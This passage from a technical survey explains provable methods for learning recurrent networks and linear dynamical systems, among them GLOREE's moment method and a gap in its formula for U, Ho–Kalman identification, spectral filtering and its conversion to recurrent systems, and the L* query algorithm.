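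The previous state $h_{t-1}$ does not depend on $x_t$, so it disappears from the second derivative with respect to $x_t$:

$$\mathbb E[y_t\otimes S_2(t)]=2\sum_j c_j\otimes a_j\otimes a_j.$$

This is a sum of $m$ rank-one terms, and tensor decomposition recovers $A_1$ and $A_2$ up to the scale and order of their rows.

$U$ is harder to recover because the learner doesn't observe $h_{t-1}$. It does observe $x_{t-1}$, which affects $y_t$ through $h_{t-1}$. The network squares $x_{t-1}$ once at time $t-1$ and again at time $t$, so the output is a polynomial of degree four in $x_{t-1}$. Its degree-four part is

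$$\sum_j c_j\Big(\sum_k U_{jk}\,(a_k^\top x_{t-1})^2\Big)^2.$$

Terms that involve $x_t$ or the earlier state $h_{t-2}$ have degree below four in $x_{t-1}$, so a fourth derivative removes them. The moment $\mathbb E[y_t\otimes S_4(t-1)]$ therefore depends only on the weights. GLOREE decomposes this moment too and then uses $A_1$ to solve for $U$. For an activation of degree $l$, the corresponding score has order $l^2$.

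### An example with one hidden unit

Take one input, one hidden unit with $a=0.5$ and $u=0.4$, an output weight of 1, and independent standard Gaussian inputs. The learner sees many two-step sequences that start from $h_0=0$. Then

$$y_2=(0.5\,x_2+0.1\,x_1^2)^2=0.25\,x_2^2+0.1\,x_1^2x_2+0.01\,x_1^4.$$

The raw average of $y_2x_2^2$ is 0.78, which includes the average output of 0.28 and so depends on the past as well. The score functions remove this contribution:

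$$\mathbb E[y_2(x_2^2-1)]=0.25\times2=0.5=2a^2,$$
$$\mathbb E[y_2(x_1^4-6x_1^2+3)]=0.01\times24=0.24=24\,u^2a^4.$$

The learner obtains $a^2=0.25$ and $u^2=0.24/(24\times0.0625)=0.16$ from these values. The fourth-order average is much noisier. The learner needs about 2,000 sequences to estimate the size of $a$ with a typical error of 5%, but about 225,000 to estimate $u$ with the same relative error, even if $a$ is known exactly.

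The two moments do not determine the signs of $a$ and $u$. Changing both signs makes no difference, because the square hides it and the network computes the same function. Changing only one sign gives a different network, in which the middle term of $y_2$ is $-0.1\,x_1^2x_2$, yet both moments stay the same. One more average settles the matter:

$$\mathbb E[y_2\,x_2\,(x_1^2-1)]=0.1\times2=0.2=4a^3u.$$

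The mixed moment is positive, so $a$ and $u$ have the same sign. GLOREE doesn't measure this moment, which would also give $u$ from less data. Estimating $u$ to within 5% this way would take about 62,000 sequences.

### Scale, sign and order

The example fixed the output weight at 1. If that weight, $w$, is also unknown, the network with $a=1$, $u=0.2$ and $w=0.25$ produces the same outputs as the one with $a=0.5$, $u=0.4$ and $w=1$. For any nonzero $s$, a learner can replace $a$ by $sa$, $u$ by $u/s$ and $w$ by $w/s^2$ without changing the outputs. With several hidden units, each has its own scale, and the units can come in any order. A learner cannot determine the scales or the order from any amount of data, but they do not affect predictions if it chooses them consistently in all three matrices.

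Sedghi and Anandkumar say that the decomposition determines the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ only up to scaling. But their main theorem bounds the distance between each estimated row and the true one without specifying scale, sign or order, so it can hold only after some normalisation. Normalisation cannot settle the sign of a row of $U$ relative to the same row of $A_1$, because flipping that sign changes the network's predictions. With ten hidden units, the two moments that GLOREE uses are consistent with up to 1,024 combinations of these signs.

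### A gap in the formula for U

There is also an error in the formula that Sedghi and Anandkumar use to recover $U$. They write the fourth-order moment as a constant times

$$\sum_j c_j\otimes M_j\otimes M_j,\qquad M_j=\sum_k U_{jk}\,a_k\otimes a_k.$$

The true derivative is symmetric in all four input indices. It is a sum of three terms, one for each way of splitting those indices into two pairs, and the formula includes only one of these terms. The three terms are equal when each row of $U$ has a single nonzero entry, as in the scalar example, but not in general.

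For example, suppose a unit computes $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now two coordinates of the same input. The formula gives equal values for the fourth derivatives $\partial_{1111}$ and $\partial_{1122}$, but they are 24 and 8. When the indices are grouped into pairs, the true derivatives form a matrix of rank 3, whereas the formula gives rank 1. The decomposition step therefore doesn't return $U$ as described, even with perfect moments. The version for higher degrees has the same gap.

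The gap is repairable. With several hidden units, the mixed moment from the scalar example becomes

$$4\sum_{j,k}U_{jk}\;c_j\otimes a_j\otimes a_k\otimes a_k,$$

which is linear in $U$. Once the learner knows $A_1$ and $A_2$, ordinary linear regression gives every entry of $U$, with the correct relative signs. This requires the rows of $A_1$ and of $A_2$ to be linearly independent, but puts no condition on the rank of $U$. It is a repair for quadratic activations with exact moments, and it doesn't come with a sample bound.

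### Networks that read in both directions

In some tasks, the network can also use later inputs. A bidirectional network has a second group of hidden units, $z_t=g(B_1x_t+Vz_{t+1})$, that processes the sequence backwards, and the network's output depends on both groups. Sedghi and Anandkumar extend their algorithm to this case and call the extension GLOREE-B.

The second-order moment at time $t$ now contains the input and output weights of both groups. Earlier inputs affect $y_t$ only through the forward units, and later inputs only through the backward units. The learner can therefore use the fourth-order score at $t-1$ for $U$ and the one at $t+1$ for $V$. It can also use these scores to tell which units belong to which group, because the moment at $t-1$ contains only the output weights of forward units. The formula for $V$ has the same gap as the one for $U$.

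### What the guarantee assumes

The main theorem covers learning from one long sequence. It states that a length polynomial in $d$, $m$, $q$, $1/\varepsilon$, the inverses of the smallest singular values of the three weight matrices and two measures of how quickly the inputs forget their past is enough for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every row. Sedghi and Anandkumar don't give the exponents. Their written proof bounds the sampling error of the second-order moment but not of the fourth-order one, on which $U$ depends. With $\|\cdot\|$ for the largest singular value of a matrix, the theorem assumes that:

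- the learner knows the score functions of the inputs;
- the inputs are real-valued vectors and form a Markov chain that forgets its starting point at a geometric rate;
- the activation is a polynomial of degree $l\ge2$;
- $A_1$, $U$ and $A_2$ have full rank;
- the inputs have length below 1 with high probability, $\|A_1\|+\|U\|\le1$, and $\|A_2\|$ is bounded;
- $\|U\|\le1/l$;
- the second-order score and its derivatives are bounded;
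- a network of this form produced the data.

The learner can realistically know the score functions when it designs the inputs. Janzamin and colleagues give polls and drug trials as examples, and an engineer who tests a device with random signals also designs the inputs. Otherwise the learner must estimate the scores from unlabelled inputs. Several methods estimate the first-order score without estimating the density, and a recursion then produces the higher-order scores. But each step of the recursion differentiates an estimate, which can magnify its errors, and the theorem doesn't account for these errors.

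The need for a smooth density rules out text, because words are discrete. Representing them as vectors doesn't help, since the inputs still take only finitely many values. This is a problem for GLOREE-B, because Sedghi and Anandkumar's main example of a use for bidirectional networks is part-of-speech tagging. Janzamin and colleagues have a version of the identity for discrete inputs, but it gives derivatives with respect to a parameter of the input distribution, and GLOREE needs derivatives with respect to the input. They also point out that learning feedforward networks with Boolean inputs includes the noisy parity problem, which is a reason to expect difficulty with discrete inputs.

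The polynomial assumption excludes sigmoids and rectified linear units, the usual activations. The assumption is needed only to recover $U$. The second-order moment gives $A_1$ and $A_2$ for any smooth activation whose average second derivative is nonzero at every unit. For the hyperbolic tangent with inputs symmetric around zero, that average is zero, and the learner has to use the third-order moment. But a sigmoid is not a polynomial, so no order of differentiation removes all the unwanted terms from the moment for $U$.

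One could approximate a sigmoid by a polynomial. *Information-Theoretic Guarantees for Recovering Low-Rank Tensors from Symmetric Rank-One Measurements* (2025) describes polynomial networks as less common in practice but expressive enough to simulate deep sigmoidal ones. For GLOREE, however, a higher degree requires much more memory and adds noise. With ten inputs, the table for $U$ has 10,000 entries per output at degree two and a billion at degree three. Sedghi and Anandkumar suggest a sketching method that avoids storing the table, but it doesn't remove the noise. For a standard Gaussian input, the average square of the score is 24 at order four and 362,880 at order nine. The theorem also assumes that the data come from a polynomial network, so it doesn't cover a sigmoidal network that a polynomial only approximates.

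The rank condition limits the size of the hidden layer. The theorem assumes full column rank, but the derivation requires the rows of $A_1$ and of $A_2$ to be linearly independent, so there can be no more hidden units than inputs or outputs. A bidirectional network needs at least as many outputs as hidden units in its two groups combined. For a single output, such as a yes-or-no label, Sedghi and Anandkumar use a third-order score instead of the second-order one. This requires an activation of degree at least three. They say that higher-order moments would also allow more hidden units than inputs.

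The condition $\|A_1\|+\|U\|\le1$ keeps the state from growing without limit. The scalar network satisfies it, since $0.5+0.4=0.9$, but this guarantees a bounded state only for inputs between $-1$ and $1$. A standard Gaussian input falls outside that range about a third of the time. If a run of large inputs pushes the state above 6.25, it keeps growing even when all later inputs are zero, because $(0.4h)^2$ is then larger than $h$. This eventually happens in a long enough sequence, so the example used many short sequences.

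Standard Gaussian inputs also violate the condition on the second-order score, because $x^2-1$ is unbounded. Confining the inputs to a fixed interval does not help, because the second-order identity needs $p$ and $p'$ to vanish at the endpoints, and a bounded $p''/p$ would then force $p$ to be zero everywhere. A smooth density with exponential tails can satisfy both conditions if its scale is small enough to make inputs above 1 rare.

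The condition $\|U\|\le1/l$ limits how long the network can remember an input, because the effect of the input is multiplied by at most $l\|U\|$ at each step. In the scalar network this factor is 0.8, so at most 1.2% of the effect remains after 20 steps. When $\|U\|=1/l$, the error bound is infinite because it contains the factor $1/(1-l\|U\|)$. For a network that has to remember an early input for hundreds of steps, the theorem therefore either does not apply or gives a bound too large to be of much use.

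When the activations are linear, second derivatives are zero, so Sedghi and Anandkumar use a separate method. First-order scores give the products $A_2^\top U^kA_1$ for every delay $k$. These products determine the weights only up to a change of basis, so the method also assumes that $A_1$ is sparse. *Provable Methods for Training Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2014) made the same assumption for feedforward networks.

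### What has followed

The paper reports no experiments with GLOREE on real or simulated data. The June version ends with the limitation that the computation and data required grow exponentially with the degree of the activation, and it leaves sigmoids and LSTMs as open problems. The November version omits that passage.

There appears to be no published correction of the formula for $U$ or extension of the guarantee to ordinary activations. In 2019 Rabusseau and colleagues described the method as limited to first-order networks with quadratic activations, and said that these do not include linear second-order networks. Quadratic networks can compute the same functions as linear second-order networks, but GLOREE cannot learn the quadratic networks that do so. For instance, two quadratic units can compute the product $h_t=x_th_{t-1}$, because it is a quarter of the difference between $(x_t+h_{t-1})^2$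 and $(x_t-h_{t-1})^2$, but the two units have the same input weight, which violates the rank condition.

Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) review methods that learn two- and three-layer feedforward networks from derivatives in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*. They explain that many results stop at two layers partly because the standard tensor decomposition is not flexible enough for deeper networks.

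*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) handles deeper networks by letting the learner choose its inputs. Its procedure recovers the weights of a multi-layer polynomial network one layer at a time, and the paper bounds how errors in earlier layers affect the next. The bounds on the number of queries and on the accuracy needed in earlier layers contain factors that can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem doesn't cover unrolled recurrent networks, whose layers share their weights and each receive a new input.

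## Learning linear dynamical systems

Linear dynamical systems are the core of state-space layers, which sequence models such as S4 and Mamba use in place of transformer attention to reduce computation. Linear dynamical systems also have the most developed learning theory, because control engineers have worked on learning them since the 1960s.

Take a system with $m$ hidden dimensions, $d$ inputs and $q$ outputs. Unrolling the equations $h_{t+1}=Ah_t+Bu_t+w_t$ and $y_t=Ch_t+Du_t+z_t$ gives

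$$y_t=Du_t+CB\,u_{t-1}+CAB\,u_{t-2}+CA^2B\,u_{t-3}+\dots+\text{noise}.$$

Each coefficient is the response to an input a certain number of steps earlier. A change of basis in the hidden vector alters $A$, $B$ and $C$ but not the responses. Most algorithms therefore estimate the responses first and then look for a system that produces them.

### From responses to a system

Ho and Kalman solved the second half of the problem in 1966. Their procedure, as set out by Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, has four steps:

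1. Arrange the responses in a Hankel matrix with the block $CA^{i+j-2}B$ in row $i$ and column $j$.
2. Let $H$ be this matrix without its last column of blocks, and $H'$ the matrix without its first.
3. Factor $H=FG$ with a singular value decomposition that keeps the $m$ largest singular values.
4. Take the first block of $F$ as $C$ and the first block of $G$ as $B$, and compute $A=F^+H'G^+$.

With exact responses, $F$ consists of the blocks $C, CA, CA^2,\dots$ and $G$ of the blocks $B, AB, A^2B,\dots$, up to a change of basis. Each block has one more factor of $A$ than the block to its left, so $H'=FAG$, and multiplying $H'$ by the pseudoinverse of $F$ on the left and that of $G$ on the right recovers $A$ in that basis.

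For a scalar system with $A=0.9$ and $B=C=1$, the responses are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&0.81\end{pmatrix},\qquad H'=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.81\\0.81&0.729\end{pmatrix}.$$

$H$ has rank one because it is the product of the column $(1,0.9)^\top$ and the row $(1,0.9)$. The first entry of the column gives $C=1$, and the first entry of the row gives $B=1$. Since $H'=0.9H$, the procedure returns $A=0.9$. If the learner instead measures the last two responses as 0.83 and 0.71, $H$ has a second nonzero singular value of 0.011. The decomposition discards this value, and the estimate of $A$ is 0.902.

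This is the spectral algorithm for weighted automata with a one-letter alphabet, where a string of $k$ letters has the value $CA^kB$. The counterpart of the rank condition is that the system is observable, meaning that every part of the hidden vector eventually affects the output, and controllable, meaning that the inputs can reach every part of that vector. $F$ and $G$ then have full rank once they contain enough blocks.

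### Estimating the responses

If the inputs are independent random vectors with mean zero and unit variance, the responses are moments:

$$\mathbb E[y_t u_{t-j}^\top]=CA^{j-1}B\qquad\text{for } j\ge1.$$

Averaging these products over a long trajectory gives an imprecise estimate because other inputs also affect $y_t$. For the scalar system, even without noise, the average over 10,000 steps estimates the first response with a typical error of 0.025. Least squares is more accurate because it fits the responses to many inputs jointly. Regressing $y_t$ on the last 44 inputs reduces the error to about 0.0002.

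Oymak and Ozay proved a finite-sample bound for this regression. They assume a single trajectory, Gaussian inputs and noise, and strict stability, which means that every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1. With a window of $L$ inputs and $N$ samples, the error in the responses is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{s}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{N_0}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the inputs and $N_0$ grows as $L(d+m+q)$, up to logarithmic factors. The term $s$ combines the output noise, the state noise and the effect of the state before the window. A longer window reduces that last effect but adds unknowns. With $A=0.9$, an input's effect falls to 1% of its initial size after 44 steps. With $A=0.999$, this takes about 4,600 steps.

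The same paper bounds how errors in the responses carry over to the matrices. If the error $e$ in the full Hankel matrix is at most a quarter of $\sigma_m(H)$, then after a suitable change of basis the error in $A$ is at most

$$\frac{50\sqrt{m\,e}\;\|H_{\text{full}}\|}{\sigma_m(H)^{3/2}}.$$

Since $e$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, the bound on the error in $A$ shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bound is also very loose. In the scalar example with two inaccurate responses, it is 7.7, while the actual error is 0.002.

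*Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm* (2025) gives bounds for the eigenvalues of $A$, which determine whether the system is stable and how quickly it reacts. *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (2025) adds a threshold to the Ho–Kalman procedure for cases where the number of hidden dimensions is unknown.

Subspace identification methods, such as MOESP and N4SID, work directly on the observed inputs and outputs instead of first estimating the responses. They relate blocks of future outputs to blocks of past inputs and outputs, after removing the effect of the future inputs. The past can influence the future only through the hidden state, so the resulting matrix has rank $m$, apart from noise. A singular value decomposition then gives estimates of the hidden states in some basis, and ordinary regression on these estimates gives $A$, $B$, $C$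 and $D$.

### Systems that never forget

The regression bound fails when an eigenvalue reaches 1. *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020) notes that such bounds grow with $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude, and that this problem arises when learning from a single trajectory. Restarting the system many times avoids the problem, but often only one trajectory is available.

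The simplest example is a running total, with $A=B=C=1$ and no noise. Here $y_t$ is the sum of all past inputs, so its variance grows in proportion to $t$. The average of $y_tu_{t-1}$ has expected value 1, but its typical error stays near 0.71 however long the trajectory is. Regression on a window of inputs has the same problem, because inputs from before the window stay in the total at full weight.

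Subtracting the previous output fixes this problem. The difference $\hat y_t=y_t-y_{t-1}$ equals $u_{t-1}$, and the average of $\hat y_tu_{t-1}$ approaches 1 with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The subtraction does not bias the average, since $y_{t-1}$ does not depend on the later input $u_{t-1}$.

Bakshi and colleagues generalise this idea to an unknown $A$. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, so some combination of $m+1$ successive outputs cancels the effect of all but the most recent inputs. But the coefficients can be very large. If $A$ has 20 eigenvalues all equal to 1, the largest coefficient is 184,756, and it would also multiply the noise. Their algorithm therefore searches for a combination that has moderate coefficients and keeps the transformed outputs bounded at every step. This is a convex problem, and observability guarantees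 that a solution exists.

The search doesn't need to check the variance directly, because if the chosen coefficients left it large, some transformed output would almost certainly exceed the limit during a long trajectory. Any coefficients that keep every transformed output within the limit are therefore good enough. The learner then averages the products of transformed outputs and inputs to estimate the responses, and runs the Ho–Kalman procedure on them.

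The guarantee requires that:

- all eigenvalues of $A$ have absolute value at most 1;
- $F$ and $G$ are well-conditioned for some number of blocks;
- $B$ and $C$ are not too small;
- the inputs are independent, with fourth moments that are not too large relative to their variance;
- the noise is independent of the inputs and has bounded variance, but need not be Gaussian.

Earlier guarantees needed further restrictions. For example, the 2016 result of Hardt, Ma and Recht on gradient descent required a condition on the characteristic polynomial. *Tensor Decompositions Meet Control Theory* (2023) extends moment methods to mixtures of linear systems.

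Bakshi and colleagues also proved that the conditioning requirement is necessary. If the smallest singular value of $F$ is below $\delta$ for every number of blocks, no algorithm can reliably estimate the matrices from fewer than about $1/\sqrt\delta$ steps. For $\delta=10^{-12}$, this is a million steps. The proof changes $B$ in a direction of the hidden space that barely affects the outputs. The changed system responds almost the same way as the original, so a short trajectory cannot distinguish them. The same bound holds for $G$.

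### Symmetric systems driven by noise

Sometimes the learner has no inputs to work with. Vu, Lokhov and Vuffray (2025), in *Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations*, study $h_{t+1}=Ah_t+w_t$, where $A$ is symmetric and strictly stable and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. In the long run,

$$\mathbb E[h_t h_{t+\ell}^\top]=\sigma^2A^\ell(I-A^2)^{-1}.$$

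The usual estimate of $A$ multiplies the table for lag 1 by the inverse of the table for lag 0. Vu and colleagues avoid the inversion by subtracting the table for lag $\ell+2$ from the one for lag $\ell$, which leaves exactly $\sigma^2A^\ell$. For $A=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, the moments at lags 0 to 3 are 5.263, 4.737, 4.263 and 3.837. Subtracting the lag 2 moment from the lag 0 moment gives 1, which is $\sigma^2$, and subtracting lag 3 from lag 1 gives 0.9, which is $\sigma^2A$.

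If the learner observes the whole vector, every entry of the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$N\ge\frac{64\,\sigma^4\big(1+2\sqrt{\log(2m^2/\delta)}\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\rho)^4}.$$

This assumes $\varepsilon<4\sigma^2/(1-\rho)^2$ and a trajectory of at least a few steps. The required length grows only logarithmically with the dimension. At $\delta=0.05$, going from 100 to 1,000 dimensions increases the length by 31%, although $A$ then has 100 times as many entries. This holds whether or not $A$ is sparse.

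Vu and colleagues point out that the data can contain fewer numbers than $A$ has unknown entries. Under the proven bound, however, this happens only in extremely high dimensions. For $\rho=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, it happens only beyond about 30 billion dimensions, and the bound at $m=100$ is 4.3 billion steps. The bound is this large mainly because of the factor $(1-\rho)^{-4}$, which is 625 times as large at $\rho=0.9$ as at $\rho=0.5$.

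The method also works when some coordinates are hidden. The matrix $A$ then has a block $A_{oo}$ that links observed coordinates to each other, a block $A_{oh}$ that links them to the hidden ones, and a block $A_{hh}$ for the hidden ones. The observed part of the estimate for $\ell=1$ gives $A_{oo}$. For $\ell=2$ it gives $A_{oo}^2+A_{oh}A_{oh}^\top$, and subtracting $A_{oo}^2$ leaves $A_{oh}A_{oh}^\top$. The estimate for $\ell=3$ adds information about $A_{hh}$. Errors accumulate from one stage to the next, so the three stages require trajectories of order $\log m$, $m^2\log m$ and $m^4\log m$. The hidden blocks can be recovered only up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden coordinates.

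### Prediction with fixed filters

A system with $A=0.999$ needs a window of thousands of inputs, but its responses $1, 0.999, 0.998,\dots$ depend on a single number. Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Learning Linear Dynamical Systems via Spectral Filtering*, exploit the fact that all such decay curves resemble one another. They consider symmetric systems whose eigenvalues $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ lie between 0 and 1, with 1 included. Without noise, the change in output from one step to the next consists of terms in $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ plus

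$$\sum_{l=1}^m c_lb_l^\top\sum_{i\ge1}\mu_i(\alpha_l)\,u_{t-1-i},\qquad \mu_i(\alpha)=(\alpha-1)\alpha^{i-1},$$

where $c_l$ and $b_l$ are the output and input weights of mode $l$. The eigenvalues enter only through the curves $\mu(\alpha)$. If a few fixed curves can approximate all of these, the learner never has to find the eigenvalues.

The best fixed curves for this purpose, on average over $\alpha$, are the leading eigenvectors $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ of

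$$Z=\int_0^1\mu(\alpha)\mu(\alpha)^\top d\alpha,\qquad Z_{ij}=\frac{2}{(i+j)^3-(i+j)}.$$

$Z$ is a Hankel matrix, and its eigenvalues shrink exponentially. For sequences of 1,000 steps, the 27th eigenvalue is about $10^{-16}$. The sum of the eigenvalues after the $k$-th equals the average squared error, over all $\alpha$, of approximating $\mu(\alpha)$ with $k$ filters. Since this error changes smoothly with $\alpha$, it must be small for every $\alpha$ if its average is tiny. At length 1,000, 26 filters therefore approximate every decay curve with a squared error of order $10^{-8}$ or less. In general, the number of filters needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the sequence length.

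The learner computes $k$ weighted sums of past inputs, one for each filter. It then predicts the output with a linear function of these sums, the two most recent inputs, and the previous output. The squared error is convex in the coefficients of this function, so gradient descent finds the best ones.

After $N$ steps, the average squared error exceeds that of the best symmetric system by at most a term of order $\log^6N/\sqrt N$, times factors that depend on the sizes of the inputs, the outputs and that system. The best system also receives the previous output before each prediction. The bound holds in the agnostic setting, even if an adversary chooses the data, and does not worsen as eigenvalues approach 1. But $\log^6N/\sqrt N$ drops below 1 only after about $10^{20}$ steps, so experiments are a better guide to practical accuracy.

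Hazan and colleagues used 25 filters to predict a noisy system with eigenvalues 0.999 and 0.5 as well as the best linear system could. EM and subspace identification produced worse models and took more than 1,000 times as long. Hazan and colleagues deliberately chose test systems that were difficult for those two methods.

This is improper learning because the learner outputs weights on filtered inputs, with no estimate of $A$ or the hidden vector, and most choices of weights do not correspond to any small symmetric system. The method is also "spectral" in a different sense from the methods for HMMs and automata. Those methods decompose a matrix of measured moments, so sampling errors affect the decomposition. Here the learner decomposes $Z$, which is given by a formula, so it can compute the eigenvectors before seeing any data.

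### Oscillating and unstable systems

Filters with alternating signs extend the method to eigenvalues between $-1$ and 0. Complex eigenvalues are harder to handle because they make the response oscillate. Slowly fading oscillations at different frequencies differ too much for a few fixed filters to approximate them all.

Hazan, Lee and colleagues (2018) also learn the frequencies in *Spectral Filtering for General Linear Dynamical Systems*, using another convex relaxation. Chang (2026) reports in *A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* that this made the bound depend on the hidden dimension, and that a later method based on Chebyshev polynomials removed the dependence.

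Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan (2026), in *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, separate hard eigenvalues from the rest. They count an eigenvalue as hard if it lacks a full set of eigenvectors, or if it lies outside the real interval from $-1$ to 1 and its effect does not fade quickly. All three eigenvalues in the radar example are hard, because position, velocity and acceleration form a chain with too few eigenvectors.

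With $k$ hard eigenvalues, the algorithm uses the last $k$ outputs, a window of recent inputs and a bank of spectral filters. The past outputs account for the hard part exactly, by the same Cayley–Hamilton argument as before. The number of learned weights is proportional to $k$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on $m$. After $N$ steps the average squared error is of order

$$\frac{k^2\log^3k\,\log^3N}{N}.$$

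The theorem assumes a noiseless, observable system and inputs that keep the outputs bounded, even if the outputs would otherwise grow without bound. Ran-Milo and colleagues also proved that, if the weights are bounded, no fixed bank of fewer than $k$ filters can work for every such system. Their counterexample is a delay line, which repeats each input after a delay that the filters cannot represent.

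They tested the method on a 503-dimensional system with three hard dimensions, one with an unstable eigenvalue of 1.3 and two forming a slowly fading oscillating pair. Each predictor had 16 weights and 200,000 steps of data. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the combined predictor's error was at most $1.7\times10^{-8}$ over five runs. The other predictors' lowest errors were $1.7\times10^{-5}$ using past outputs and inputs, $5.2\times10^{-3}$ using spectral filters alone, and 0.38 using recent inputs alone.

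### Turning the filters into a recurrent system

Spectral filters are easy to train but slow to run, because each prediction needs weighted sums over the whole history. A recurrent system only has to update its state. For example, the update $s_t=\alpha s_{t-1}+u_t$ stores the sum $u_t+\alpha u_{t-1}+\alpha^2u_{t-2}+\dots$ in a single number.

In *SpectraLDS*, Shah, Fortgang and colleagues (2025) convert the filters into such updates. They draw $h\ge k$ decay rates $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_h$ at random and write each decay curve as a combination of the $k$ filters. Inverting this relation expresses each filter as a combination of decay curves. The result is a linear dynamical system with the decay rates on the diagonal of $A$. Since the filters do not depend on the data, one conversion works for every model that uses the same filters.

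For filters of length $L$, the conversion error is at most a constant times

$$\lambda_{\max}\,h\,e^{-k/\log L},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how much the inversion magnifies errors. When $h$ is close to $k$, this factor can be exponentially large in $k$ and cancel the benefit of the small exponential. Shah and colleagues found in experiments that it falls quickly as $h$ grows, but they have no proof of this, so the guarantee depends on a quantity that one has to check numerically.

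In practice, Shah and colleagues draw about 10,000 decay rates, most of them close to 1 or $-1$, and greedily select a small subset. For 24 filters, 80 decay rates give a mean squared error of $7.7\times10^{-19}$. The alternating-sign filters need another 80. The calculation uses 64-bit arithmetic, and they do not know whether it would be stable at lower precision.

They then converted the filters in a language model with 340 million parameters. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 39.20 before the conversion and 39.03 after, a difference within the measurement error. Up to about 16,000 tokens, the converted model ran no faster than the original, but on longer texts its running time grew only in proportion to the length.

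Shah and colleagues describe this as the first provable way to identify a symmetric system with accuracy that does not depend on its hidden dimension or the length of its memory. The recovered system reproduces the true system's responses, but its eigenvalues are drawn at random and give no information about the true ones. So estimating how quickly a physical process decays still requires a method like Ho–Kalman.

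### From nonlinear data to a linear system

Galanti, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Distillation*, extended the conversion to data from nonlinear systems. The first stage is the algorithm of Dogariu and colleagues, which filters past outputs as well as past inputs. Its analysis compares the predictor with an observer, a linear system that corrects its own state whenever a prediction is wrong:

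$$\hat h_{t+1}=A\hat h_t+Bu_t+K(y_t-C\hat h_t).$$

The error in $\hat h_t$ evolves according to $A-KC$ instead of $A$. If the system is observable, a suitable $K$ can move the eigenvalues of $A-KC$ to real values below 1, where the filters work well. The learner never needs to compute $K$, because the existence of a good observer guarantees that good weights exist.

The difficulty of a system then depends on its best observer, through

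$$Q_\star=\min_K\;\frac{\max\{1,\log\kappa(A-KC)\}}{1-\rho(A-KC)},$$

where $\kappa$ is large when the eigenvectors are nearly dependent. After conversion to a recurrent system, the average squared error over $N$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{Q_\star^2\log(Q_\star)\log^7N}{\sqrt N}+\lambda_{\max}^2\,e^{-2k/\log N}$$

with high probability, up to further logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning and the second is the cost of the conversion. The theorem assumes bounded signals, dynamics that never push two states further apart, and an observable linear approximation of the nonlinear system, whose dimension appears in the bound only through $Q_\star$.

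Galanti and colleagues first tested the method on linear systems with 64 hidden dimensions, 16 inputs, 16 outputs and $\rho=0.999$. The table shows the mean squared error on new data and the time for one training run. The spectral results are for the recurrent system after conversion. Except in the second row, training used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

| Model | Symmetric $A$ | Asymmetric $A$ | Time |
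|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filters | $2.3\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | 5 s |
| Spectral filters, online Newton step | $1.6\times10^{-7}$ | $5.7\times10^{-7}$ | 122 s |
| Diagonal linear system, trained directly | $9.2\times10^{-3}$ | $7.2\times10^{-2}$ | 13 s |
| General linear system, trained directly | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ | $1.5\times10^{-3}$ | 404 s |
| Linear function of the last 512 steps | 0.53 | 2.9 | 4 s |

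The four recurrent models have about the same number of parameters. With Adam, the spectral model was clearly better on symmetric systems but only matched the general linear system on asymmetric ones, though it trained in a fraction of the time. The much larger advantage in the second row comes from the online Newton step, an optimiser that uses the curvature of a convex loss. Its guarantees don't apply to the directly trained systems, because their loss is non-convex. The last model also has a convex loss, but it has more than ten times as many parameters as the recurrent models and Adam did not train it well, so convexity alone is not enough.

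In the nonlinear tests, models learned to imitate an expert controller on simulated robots. The converted systems matched or outperformed linear systems trained directly.

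## Learning from a model that answers queries

So far the learner has mostly had no choice over its data. If the source is a trained model or a running program, the learner can instead choose a history and ask how it continues, which makes noisy parity easy to learn. Suppose the source emits 100 random bits and then a label, which is the parity of some of those bits, flipped 10% of the time. The learner supplies a history of 100 zeros, asks for the label 15 times and takes the majority answer. It repeats this with only the first bit set to 1, then only the second, and so on. If every majority is correct, setting a bit to 1 changes the majority answer exactly when that bit is part of the parity. These 1,515 queries identify all the bits in the parity with a probability above 99%, even if there are 50 of them.

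### Tables and counterexamples

The classic query algorithm is L*, which Angluin published in 1987 for deterministic finite automata. The learner keeps a table with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns, and fills each cell by asking whether the automaton accepts the joined string. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states. The learner adds beginnings until every one-letter extension of a beginning has a row that is already in the table. It then treats the distinct rows as states and submits the resulting automaton as a hypothesis. Each counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row, so for an automaton with $s$ states the learner submits at most $s$ hypotheses.

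In the weighted version, the table is a block of the Hankel matrix, and the learner looks for linearly independent rows instead of distinct ones. Take the function that returns 1 plus the number of *a*'s in a string of *a*'s and *b*'s. The learner starts with the empty string as its only row and column, where the value is 1. The value of *a* is 2 and that of *b* is 1, so the first hypothesis doubles the value at every *a* and ignores every *b*. This is correct until a string contains two *a*'s. The counterexample *aa* has the value 3, but the hypothesis gives 4. The learner adds *a* as a row and a column, which gives the block

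$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

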